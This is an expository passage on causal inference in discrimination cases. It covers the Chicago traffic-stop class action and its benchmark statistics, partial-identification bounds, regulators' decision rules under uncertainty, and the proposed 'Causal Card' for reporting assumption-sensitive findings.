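McCleskey's own expert testified that statistical models "do not depict the experience of a single individual". The statistician Philip Dawid has developed this objection. In *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021), he and Musio separate predicting what an action will do from deciding whether it caused something that has already happened. Their example is a lawsuit by more than 3,000 women who claimed that the cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to prove both that the drug can cause diabetes and that it caused theirs. The court let the first claim go forward only for the highest dose and rejected the second in the two test cases.

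Good experiments can answer the general question about the drug. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) explains that for an individual, even the best possible data usually narrow the answer only to an interval. Dawid and colleagues say the interval applies to an individual only if that person is similar to the people in the data, given everything the analyst knows. They warn that this will often be untrue. McCleskey's prosecutor, for example, may have known something about the case that Baldus's questionnaires did not record.

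The comparison also has to be specific. "If Ann had not taken two aspirins" could mean that she took none, or three, or a different drug. For McCleskey, "if the officer had been Black" could mean that only the officer's race was different, or that his death also drew less attention from newspapers and politicians. The second comparison includes more of the ways race could matter.

These objections count against claims of certainty, but a civil court does not require it, and other evidence about an individual has the same weakness. A witness who saw a manager insult an applicant cannot know how the manager would have treated someone else. *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination* (2018) notes that proof for a particular plaintiff in practice relies on indirect evidence, such as inconsistencies in how an employer applies its rules. The bounds at least show how much of the conclusion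 comes from the data and how much from assumptions.

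## Traffic stops in Chicago: an incomplete benchmark in a class action

McCleskey had to show that race had changed his own sentence. In *Wilkins v. City of Chicago*, five Chicago drivers are asking a federal court for an order that would change how the police treat everyone, so figures for whole groups come closer to what they have to prove. They sued in June 2023 with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois, and the city is now the only defendant.

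The plaintiffs say that when the police cut back on stopping and frisking pedestrians, they began stopping huge numbers of Black and Latino drivers instead. Judge Mary Rowland notes in *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (Rowland, 2026) that traffic stops rose from about 83,000 in 2014 to nearly 600,000 in 2019. The City denies that it has any "mass traffic stop program", but it accepts that from 2016 it encouraged more traffic enforcement to reduce violent crime.

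The suit began with four claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Wilkins v. City of Chicago*. In June 2024 the judge dismissed the one under Title VI, a federal ban on discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, because a city as a whole does not count as such a programme. The plaintiffs withdrew another, under the state constitution. Two remain:

- Under the Equal Protection Clause, the plaintiffs must prove both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose.
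- Under the Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003, they argue that a disproportionate burden on Black and Latino drivers is enough if the City has no legitimate justification for it.

One clause of the Illinois act bans discrimination on grounds of race, and the next bans methods of administration that have a discriminatory effect. Rowland's ruling cites only the first clause, so the plaintiffs may still have to defend their reading of the act.

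### Crashes as a benchmark

Police may stop a driver only for a traffic violation, but nobody records every violation. Researchers therefore compare stops with a benchmark, a stand-in for the people police could have stopped.

The plaintiffs' paid expert is Dean Knox, whose research on police stops appears earlier. His *Declaration of Dean Knox, Ph.D* (2025) uses drivers at fault in crashes as the benchmark for moving violations, such as speeding. Between 2015 and 2024, Black and Latino drivers made up 66.2% of drivers at fault and 79.4% of drivers police stopped for moving violations. Relative to at-fault crashes, police stopped them (79.4/66.2)/(20.6/33.8), or about 2.0, times as often as everyone else. Knox concludes that Black and Latino drivers were twice as likely to be stopped as white drivers who drove as dangerously.

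He concedes two limits. Officers recorded the race of stopped drivers from their own impressions, while he estimated the race of drivers at fault from their surnames. He also lacked home addresses, which would have sharpened the estimates because neighbourhoods differ so much in racial make-up. He had asked the City for the addresses and for the surnames of stopped drivers, but did not get them. Crashes are also a poor guide to some violations, such as not wearing a seat belt, which does not cause crashes but accounted for about 7% of the moving-violation stops.

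The City produced surnames in January 2026, and Knox updated his results in a *Supplemental Declaration* (2026). *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Plaintiffs' Refiled Motion for Class Certification* (DiCola, Block and colleagues, 2026) summarises them. Officers had recorded more than 150,000 Latino drivers as white. With the new data, Black drivers were 1.85 times as likely as white drivers to be stopped for moving violations, and Latino drivers were 1.11 times as likely. A figure for the two groups together must lie between these numbers, so the new data reduced the overall gap from the original estimate of 2.0.

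The result for Black drivers can withstand much more error than the result for Latino drivers. Suppose crash data could overstate or understate each group's violation rate, relative to that of white drivers, by a factor of up to 1.25. The ratio for Black drivers would then lie between 1.5 and 2.3, and the ratio for Latino drivers between 0.9 and 1.4. Only the first range excludes 1, which would mean equal treatment.

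### Equipment stops and the missing benchmark

About 62% of the reported stops were for equipment faults, such as a broken light, or for licence and registration offences. Crash data are of little use for estimating who commits these offences. Knox found no good alternative and used a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that estimated from GPS data who drives on Chicago's roads. Black drivers accounted for 26.4% of the miles driven and 58.5% of the equipment stops.

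Knox writes that Black drivers are "subject to 2.9 times more equipment stops" per mile than other drivers. This is easy to misread, because Black drivers' stop rate per mile is (58.5/26.4)/(41.5/73.6), or 3.9 times the rate for other drivers, and 2.9 is the excess over an equal rate. Knox gives the 3.9 figure in a footnote, but the 2.9 figure appears in Rowland's ruling. For moving violations, "twice as likely" is a plain ratio.

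Knox acknowledges that drivers who cover the same distance may not commit the same number of violations. He therefore gives a break-even ratio, the ratio of violation rates at which the stops would be consistent with race-neutral enforcement. For equipment violations, that ratio is higher than 2.9. If Black drivers committed these violations 2.9 times as often per mile as other drivers, each of their violations would still be about 1.4 times as likely to lead to a stop.

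Knox does not turn the break-even ratio into a range, but his figures are enough to derive one. Stops per mile equal violations per mile multiplied by the chance that a violation leads to a stop. Dividing the figures for Black drivers by those for other drivers gives

enforcement ratio = 3.9 / violation ratio

The violation ratio is how many times as often Black drivers commit equipment violations per mile, and the enforcement ratio is how many times as likely each of their violations is to end in a stop. The table also applies the formula to licence and registration offences, for which the stop ratio is 4.5.

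| Violation ratio | Enforcement ratio, equipment | Enforcement ratio, licence and registration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 3.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 4.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

If Black drivers commit equipment violations between one and two times as often as other drivers, the enforcement ratio is between 2.0 and 3.9. It falls to 1 only if Black drivers commit these violations 3.9 times as often. Without a limit on how much the violation rates can differ, the data are consistent with any positive enforcement ratio.

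The violation ratio is a sensitivity parameter, and its limit of 2 is a judgement, not a measurement. The ratio could well be above 1, since people with less money may put off repairs and renewals. The enforcement ratio also depends on the mileage figure. If Black drivers accounted for 35% of the miles instead of 26.4%, the stop ratio would be 2.6, and a violation ratio of 2 would leave an enforcement ratio of 1.3.

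Cameras like those Knox and colleagues proposed for highways could help measure both unknowns by showing who drives past and which cars have broken lights or expired registrations. Researchers would still have to estimate the drivers' race.

The comparison group is a smaller problem. The GPS data do not separate Latino from white drivers, so Knox could compare Black drivers only with all other drivers. If police also stop Latino drivers too often, the gap between Black and white drivers is larger than 3.9.

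### Stops that nobody reported

Illinois requires police to report every traffic stop to the state, including the driver's race. Chicago police reported about 3.7 million stops between 2015 and 2024, but dispatchers logged about 5.8 million. Knox estimates that at least 42% of stops in 2024 went unreported. *Chicago Police Promised to 'Fix' Secret Traffic Stops* (Sabino 2026, in *Bolts*) found that police were making fewer stops but still not reporting half of them.

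The dispatch records do not include race, so Knox could not use them to compare groups. Black drivers accounted for 57.9% of reported stops of all kinds, but about 36% of all stops are missing from the reports. The worst-case bounds on Black drivers' share of all stops are therefore 37%, if none of the missing stops involved a Black driver, and 73%, if all of them did. If the mileage figure is right, police stopped Black drivers between 1.6 and 7.5 times as often per mile as other drivers, whatever the missing records would show.

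The same is not true of the enforcement ratio, which would be about 0.8 if no unreported stop involved a Black driver and Black drivers also committed violations twice as often. That combination is far-fetched. Dispatch records show the most stops per officer in districts with few white residents. Officers in Englewood, where 1.2% of residents are white, averaged 121 stops a year, compared with 42 in Town Hall, where 71% are white.

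Missing records also weaken the comparison of searches. Police found contraband in 28.7% of searches of Black drivers and about 34.6% of comparable searches of white drivers, which suggests a lower standard for searching Black drivers, though the usual objection to outcome tests applies. But the overall success rate rose from 12.3% in 2017 to 55.5% in 2024, and Knox notes that officers may have failed to report searches that found nothing.

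### The City's objections and the ruling

The City opposed a class action, arguing that officers decide on each stop individually. It also criticised Knox for not adjusting for crime rates, household income or the allocation of police, and for combining Black and Latino drivers.

On 27 July 2026 Rowland certified a class of all Black and Latino people whom Chicago police have pulled over since June 2021 or will pull over in future. Certification lets one case decide a question the members share, and it is not a finding of discrimination. Rowland wrote that the City's challenge to the statistics "gets the order of operations backwards", because whether the programme discriminates is a question for the next stage.

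She nevertheless answered the point about crime. In *Floyd v. City of New York*, a 2012 class action over pedestrian stops, the statistics adjusted for crime because officers need reasonable suspicion of a crime to stop a pedestrian. Traffic stops require a traffic violation, so the right benchmark is the rate at which each group commits them. Knox had a proxy for that rate for moving violations but not for other violations. Rowland acknowledged this gap but found that no precedent required a proxy for the others at this stage. In 2021 another judge had refused to certify an equal protection class in a suit over Chicago's pedestrian stops, partly because those plaintiffs had no statistical expert.

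Her answer is sound if the question is whether police treat violations equally. Income matters to that question only through the violation ratio, and Knox replies similarly, citing his break-even figures. Crime rates matter more when the question is why police concentrated stops where they did. The City says it sent officers to high-crime areas, and adjusting for crime would help test that explanation.

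An invented example shows how large a disparity deployment alone could produce. Suppose police act on 4% of violations in one half of a city and 1% in the other, and officers ignore race. Black drivers do 80% of their driving in the first half, other drivers do 20% of theirs there, and all drivers commit violations equally often. Police then act on 3.4% of Black drivers' violations and 1.6% of other drivers', an enforcement ratio of 2.1.

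Knox's figures suggest that deployment is part of the explanation in Chicago. Police made 1.4 moving-violation stops per crash in mostly non-white areas and fewer than 0.9 elsewhere. His update also adjusts for the hours officers have free for patrol. Officers in majority non-white districts were still 46.7% more likely to make a stop for each dangerous driving incident they could have observed in those hours.

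But deployment between districts cannot explain gaps within one district. In Near North, where 71% of residents are white, Black drivers accounted for 14.7% of road use but 39.7% of equipment stops. Their stop rate per mile was 3.8 times that of other drivers, almost the same as the citywide ratio.

### Unequal impact and intent after 2025

The two remaining claims depend on different causal quantities. On the plaintiffs' reading of the Illinois act, the enforcement ratio is close to the quantity they need, because it includes the effect of sending more officers to Black neighbourhoods. If the ratio is 2.0 or more, the burden is unequal even if no officer noticed a driver's race. The City could then defend the programme by showing a legitimate justification, such as a reduction in shootings.

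For the equal protection claim, the plaintiffs need to show that race influenced the decisions themselves. Under *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), that means showing that officials chose a policy because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. For deployment, the question is whether commanders would have ordered as many stops in the same neighbourhoods if the level of violence were the same but most residents were white. An enforcement ratio of 3.9 is compatible with either answer. A gap inside a single district is better evidence about how individual officers treat drivers, but its size again depends on the violation ratio.

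Federal policy has moved towards the second question. In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unequal effects. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the ban on practices with unequal effects from its Title VI regulations. Private plaintiffs had been unable to sue under that ban since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, so the change mainly affects cases that the government might have brought. A police department that receives federal money now has less reason to fear a federal case based on a disparity alone.

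The order did not repeal any statute. Workers can still sue over unequal impact under Title VII, and state laws such as the Illinois act still apply. But where the law bars only intentional discrimination, a plaintiff needs evidence that race had a direct effect and that there was a purpose behind it. A bound on the total disparity is no longer enough by itself to support a claim.

The Chicago plaintiffs are looking for that evidence in the City's files. A police chief who testified for them as an expert concluded that the department's leaders would have been "well aware" of the racial make-up of the neighbourhoods they targeted, but under *Feeney* awareness alone is not enough. Emails show that commanders pressed officers for more stops and that one superintendent demanded at least 10,000 a week, but an official worried only about shootings could have sent the same emails.

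In August 2026, ABC7 Chicago's *CPD leaders to testify about traffic stops-turned-searches strategy, origins outside of Chicago* reported that a federal judge had ordered eight former superintendents to answer questions under oath about the strategy. One of them, Larry Snelling, had told the station in 2024 that the strategy was not the city's policy.

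## What an interval that includes zero does and does not show

Without a limit on how much violation rates can differ, the Chicago traffic data are consistent with any enforcement ratio, and each side can describe that result in the way that suits it. Berkeley's department A and the New York police data without the monotonicity assumption also gave intervals that include zero. People tend to respond to such an interval by saying that "no discrimination was found", that "discrimination cannot be ruled out", that "the study is useless", or that "the midpoint is the best guess".

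### Two employers with the same records

Suppose two employers each receive 1,000 applications, half of them from members of some group, and each hires 200 members and 200 nonmembers. One employer hires at random. The other attracts members who are better qualified than its nonmember applicants, and it rejects 100 of those members whom it would have hired had they been nonmembers. The two employers' records look the same, so the worst-case interval for the average effect of membership is −0.50 to +0.50 for both.

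"No discrimination was found" is true of both employers, so it is not evidence about either. To conclude that there was no discrimination, we must also assume that the analysis would probably have detected it. Worst-case bounds cannot meet this condition because they include zero whatever the employer does. A narrow interval can come much closer to meeting it. If the effect lies between −0.02 and +0.01, membership makes little difference on average, although the employer may still reject some members and favour others in similar numbers.

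Discrimination cannot be ruled out for either employer, even the one who draws names from a hat. This is a reason for suspicion only if a fair employer could have ruled it out. A fair employer might be able to do that by rerunning its screening software with the group membership changed on every file, but not if the only evidence is a list of who got the job.

A study can be useful without settling whether the effect is zero, because many decisions depend on some other number. A regulator who can pursue only employers where membership lowers applicants' chances by at least 20 percentage points can drop a case if the interval is −0.15 to +0.05, since the reduction is then at most 15 points.

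An interval that is uninformative alone may be useful when combined with others, as the separate ranges for the New York bail judges were.

The midpoint does worst as a best guess. Suppose a third employer hires 10 of 200 members and 80 of 800 nonmembers. The worst-case interval is −0.27 to +0.73, so its midpoint is +0.23. Anyone using it would conclude that membership raises an applicant's chance of being hired by 23 percentage points, even though this employer hires only 9% of all applicants and hires nonmembers at twice the rate of members. Using the midpoint amounts to assuming that the employer would have hired exactly half of the members had they been nonmembers, and half of the nonmembers had they been members.

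The midpoint also depends on how the analyst expresses the effect. If police act on Black drivers' violations between half and twice as often as on white drivers', the midpoint of the ratio is 1.25, which suggests that police treat Black drivers more harshly. If the analyst instead divides the white rate by the Black rate, the interval is the same, but the midpoint now suggests that police treat white drivers more harshly. A best guess requires some view of which values are more likely, and the bounds do not provide one.

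### What the bounds allow people to conclude

Knox proposes using bounds to judge competing claims by researchers, police departments and plaintiffs. Anyone can reject a claim outside the bounds, while someone who makes a claim inside them has to explain where the extra information came from.

In the original hiring example, where the employer hired 30% of members and 50% of nonmembers, the interval was −0.60 to +0.40. An expert who says the effect is −0.70 is wrong, whatever the expert assumes about hidden causes. An effect of −0.20 is within the interval, but an expert who claims that value needs an assumption, such as that no hidden cause affects both membership and hiring.

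An expert who says that the effect is zero needs as much support for that claim as one who picks any other value in the interval, although zero is often treated as the cautious answer. If membership made no difference to anybody, something else must account for the 20-point gap in hiring rates, and the employer's side should have to say what that might be.

Bounds can also show which assumptions matter most. Cooper and colleagues call an assumption stronger if violating it would change more of what a study can show. By that measure, monotonicity was much stronger than the severity assumption in the New York police data. Cooper and colleagues suggest that researchers concentrate on the most consequential assumptions, or look for data that make them unnecessary. In New York, that would mean trying to find out how often officers stop white people whom they would have ignored if they were Black.

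The ranking of assumptions can depend on the order in which an analyst adds them. In the hiring example, monotonicity by itself cuts the upper end of the interval from +0.40 to 0. If the analyst has already assumed that each missing hiring rate is within 10 points of the rate implied by no hidden causes, the interval is −0.30 to −0.10, and monotonicity changes nothing. It therefore helps to measure each assumption's effect both by adding it to the records alone and by dropping it from the full set. Neither comparison shows whether an assumption is true, and one that changes the interval a lot may be well supported.

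### Credibility against precision

In 2003 Manski named the underlying trade-off the law of decreasing credibility, which holds that the more an analyst assumes, the less reason there is to believe the result. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, describes this as a dilemma because stronger assumptions also give stronger conclusions. Manski also points out that strong enough assumptions can produce complete certainty from any data.

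Part of the law is simple logic, since adding an assumption to a set cannot make the whole set more likely to be true. The law does not help to compare assumptions when neither includes the other, as with monotonicity and the 10-point limit. It also does not provide a measure of credibility. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, notes that the Oxford English Dictionary defines "credible" as believable and "believable" as credible.

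Other critics complain that honest bounds are too wide to act on. In 1954 the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey, reviewing Alfred Kinsey's survey of sexual behaviour, suggested allowing for the worst error that missing answers could cause. By 1977 Cochran had decided that the resulting figures were too large to be useful. Manski observes that many researchers still prefer single estimates, even when the basis for them is weak. He attributes this to incentives, since other scientists value strong new findings and the public wants simple answers.

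A single estimate adds an assumption to the interval but no information about the employer. Researchers who want to avoid both the interval and the assumption often switch to a question they can answer precisely, such as the effect on the small group of people who responded to a letter. Manski compares this to looking for lost keys under a lamppost because the light is better there. The comparison is unfair when the new question is the one in dispute. For example, women whom department A rejected would care more about how it treated the women who applied than about how it would have treated everyone else.

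The complaint is right, however, that someone still has to decide what to do, and an interval alone does not settle that.

### Whether to investigate an employer

Suppose a regulator relaxes the 10-point limit in the hiring example to 20 points. The interval becomes −0.40 to 0. If membership never helps anyone, between 0 and 400 of the 1,000 applicants miss out on a job because of it. An investigation would prevent the same number of lost jobs among next year's applicants, but it would take up the agency's staff and disrupt the firm. The regulator considers these burdens, together, as bad as 250 lost jobs. The table gives the losses at the two ends of the interval.

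| | Nobody would lose a job | 400 people would lose a job | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Do not investigate | 0 | 400 | 400 | 150 |

Under the maximin rule, or worst-case rule, the regulator chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that means investigating, since 250 is less than 400. Minimax regret instead uses each option's regret, which is how much worse it is than the best option available in the same circumstances. If nobody would lose a job, investigating is 250 worse than doing nothing. If 400 people would, doing nothing is 150 worse than investigating. The regulator would choose the option with the smaller maximum regret, which is doing nothing.

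The worst-case rule favours investigating whenever the cost is below 400, and minimax regret favours it whenever the cost is below 200, the midpoint of the interval. The midpoint can therefore be a reasonable basis for this kind of decision even though it is not a good estimate of the true value.

Manski prefers minimax regret because a choice with small maximum regret is close to the best one whatever the truth is. The worst-case rule works poorly when the regulator has only an employer's records. Judging by its records alone, the employer that draws names from a hat could be depriving 500 people of a job. Under the rule, the regulator would investigate it and every employer like it, unless the cost of an investigation outweighed the loss of 500 jobs.

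A regulator who can defend probabilities for the possible effects does not need either rule. If there is an 80% chance that nobody would lose a job and a 20% chance that 400 people would, the expected loss is 80 jobs, and an investigation is worthwhile if it costs less than losing 80 jobs would. Manski recommends the two rules for cases in which nobody can defend such probabilities. He also accepts that no rule can guarantee the best choice when the better option depends on something unknown, so the most one can say is that the choice was reasonable.

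With the same data, whether the agency may investigate this employer can depend on who bears the burden of proof. If the agency must first show discrimination, it cannot investigate, because the interval includes zero. If the employer must show that it does not discriminate, the agency can investigate, because the interval also extends to −0.40.

A burden of proof can also be a matter of degree. Suppose the regulator counts the regret from an unnecessary investigation three times as heavily as the regret from missed discrimination. Under minimax regret, investigating is then worthwhile only if it costs less than 100 jobs, instead of 200. An investigation harms a fair employer less than a penalty does, so the same interval can justify an investigation but be far too weak to support a verdict.

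### Choosing among many employers

A regulator with many similar employers can investigate some and not others. Manski shows that, under the minimax-regret criterion, it should choose which ones to investigate at random. The share to investigate is the largest possible loss from doing nothing when investigating would be better, divided by the sum of that loss and the largest possible loss from investigating when doing nothing would be better. In the example, this is 150/(150 + 250), or 37.5%. The largest regret is then about 94 jobs per employer, compared with 150 if the regulator investigates none and 250 if it investigates all.

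The investigations would also show how common discrimination is among such employers, so the regulator could adjust the share the next year. Manski reports that people object to dividing treatments this way because it treats equals unequally. He replies that everyone has the same chance beforehand, even though the results differ. An agency without the staff to inspect every firm has to choose which ones to inspect, and a random choice is harder to abuse than an official's discretion.

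Kline and Walters (2019) analysed a similar problem in *Audits as Evidence*, an early version of *Reasonable Doubt*, using the fake-résumé experiments. They imagined an auditor such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US employment discrimination law, and assigned a fixed loss to each wrongful investigation and each missed discriminator. The auditor should investigate a job if the probability of discrimination in hiring for it exceeds a threshold that depends on these losses. For example, the threshold is 80% if a wrongful investigation is four times as bad as a missed discriminator.

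The callback data do not determine that probability exactly, so Kline and Walters also considered an auditor who guards against the worst distribution of discrimination that fits the data. In the 2019 version, this auditor investigated more jobs than one who trusted a single model, mainly to avoid missing many mild discriminators. In the 2020 version, the auditor investigated only slightly fewer. At the thresholds a regulator might realistically use, the unobservable part of the distribution hardly affects the expected losses, so partial identification need not prevent a decision.

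### Choosing assumptions to win

Worst-case bounds on an average effect always include zero when hidden causes are possible, so a defendant who persuades a court to accept no assumptions will never lose on the statistics. Refusing all assumptions decides the question before anyone looks at the data, even though it sounds like scientific caution.

A claimant, by contrast, is tempted to choose a limit small enough to exclude zero. In the hiring example, any limit on hidden causes below 20 points puts the whole interval below zero. An expert who has already done the calculation might argue for a limit of 15 points, which gives −0.35 to −0.05, and not mention that the interval includes zero at 20.

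The employer may instead be the one relying on a strong assumption. A regression in which equally qualified members and nonmembers do equally well is evidence of no direct effect only if it leaves out nothing important. If the employer presents such a regression, the claimant has a reason to ask for weaker assumptions. Manski calls choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion "conflating science and advocacy". He uses "dueling certitudes" for contradictory results that two experts present as certain, each under different assumptions.

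Requiring experts to state their assumptions in advance could limit this. Cooper and colleagues suggest that researchers choose their assumptions as soon as they have defined the estimand, perhaps in a public registration. A court could ask each expert to file an estimand, a causal graph and a limit on hidden causes, with reasons, before seeing the outcomes. Each expert could then also calculate the interval under the other's assumptions. The claimant's expert could no longer choose a limit of 15 points after learning that the result fails at 20.

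Such a rule would not stop an expert from choosing an assumption whose effect is obvious beforehand. Monotonicity can only remove the values on one side of zero, so a claimant's expert can propose it before looking at the data. In cases like the New York police stops, the data have been public for years, and every expert has probably seen the results. Some problems also appear only during the analysis, as when dispatch records in Chicago showed how many stops officers had not reported. Experts should be able to revise their assumptions for such reasons if they disclose the change and also report the original interval.

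The reasons for a limit matter more than when an expert files it. A limit of 15 points filed early is still arbitrary if nobody can explain it. An employer who rejects the limit should also have to give a reason, by naming a difference between members and nonmembers that could plausibly exceed it.

### Causal humility

Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, address what happens to uncertainty once a causal analysis leaves the analysts' hands. Their concern is "causal authority", the weight that an explanation gains when an institution uses it to assign blame or approve a system. They note that institutions may play down uncertainty when they want to go ahead with something and emphasise it when they want to put off fixing a problem. They propose four requirements:

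- Analysts should disclose any assumption or omission that could change the conclusion.
- Others should be able to challenge the conclusion when a different defensible causal account would lead to a different one.
- "Unresolved" should be an acceptable result, with an explanation of what is unresolved and what evidence might help.
- The strength of the claim, and of any action based on it, should match the strength of the evidence.

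The fourth requirement does not mean waiting for certainty. Zanna and colleagues write that uncertainty about serious harm may justify extra precaution, and the regulator described above faces a similar problem.

To keep these qualifications attached to a finding, they propose a document called a Causal Card, which has six parts. It describes one claim as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. The label applies to the claim and not to the whole causal graph, since the same graph may give good support for one conclusion and little for another. A card for the hiring example might look like this:

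| Part of the card | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and claim | One employer's hiring; membership lowers applicants' chances on average |
| Causal model | Membership affects hiring directly and through the diploma; hidden causes may affect both membership and hiring |
| Assumptions and omissions | Hidden causes shift each missing hiring rate by at most 10 points; the records omit home towns |
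| Stability | −0.30 to −0.10; reaches zero at 20 points |
| Status | Assumption-sensitive |
| Response | Investigate, but announce no finding of discrimination |

Zanna and colleagues tried the idea on the Adult dataset, US census records that researchers often use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They ran three algorithms that learn causal graphs from data, then looked for paths from race, sex, age and marital status to income.

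The algorithms produced different graphs. PC found a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect paths, for example through marital status and working hours. Greedy Equivalence Search found a much sparser graph, with a direct arrow from sex to income but no path from race. Fast Causal Inference, which Rho and colleagues used for COMPAS, left most of the arrows without a definite direction and fully established only a path from marital status to income. None of the four attributes had an established path to income in all three graphs.

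The algorithms' results differ partly because they make different assumptions. PC and Greedy Equivalence Search assume no hidden common causes, while Fast Causal Inference allows for them. An analyst who had run only Greedy Equivalence Search might have reported that race does not affect income. Zanna and colleagues would allow only the weaker claim that this method, with these variables, found no path from race to income. The data do not record discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to education, so a missing arrow is weak evidence that race has no effect.

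The exercise shows that there is disagreement but not how large it is. Three graphs do not provide bounds, because the true graph may not be among them, and Zanna and colleagues do not claim that the three are equally believable. Fixing the estimand and calculating its range over every graph that experts consider plausible would give a firmer result.

The proposal also has no general rule for deciding which alternative models are plausible enough to count, and it includes no test of whether the cards change what institutions do. A company that wanted to avoid responsibility could propose a far-fetched model and have a well-supported finding marked "unresolved". The proposal's best protection against this is that analysts may exclude implausible models if they state their reasons, which others can then dispute.
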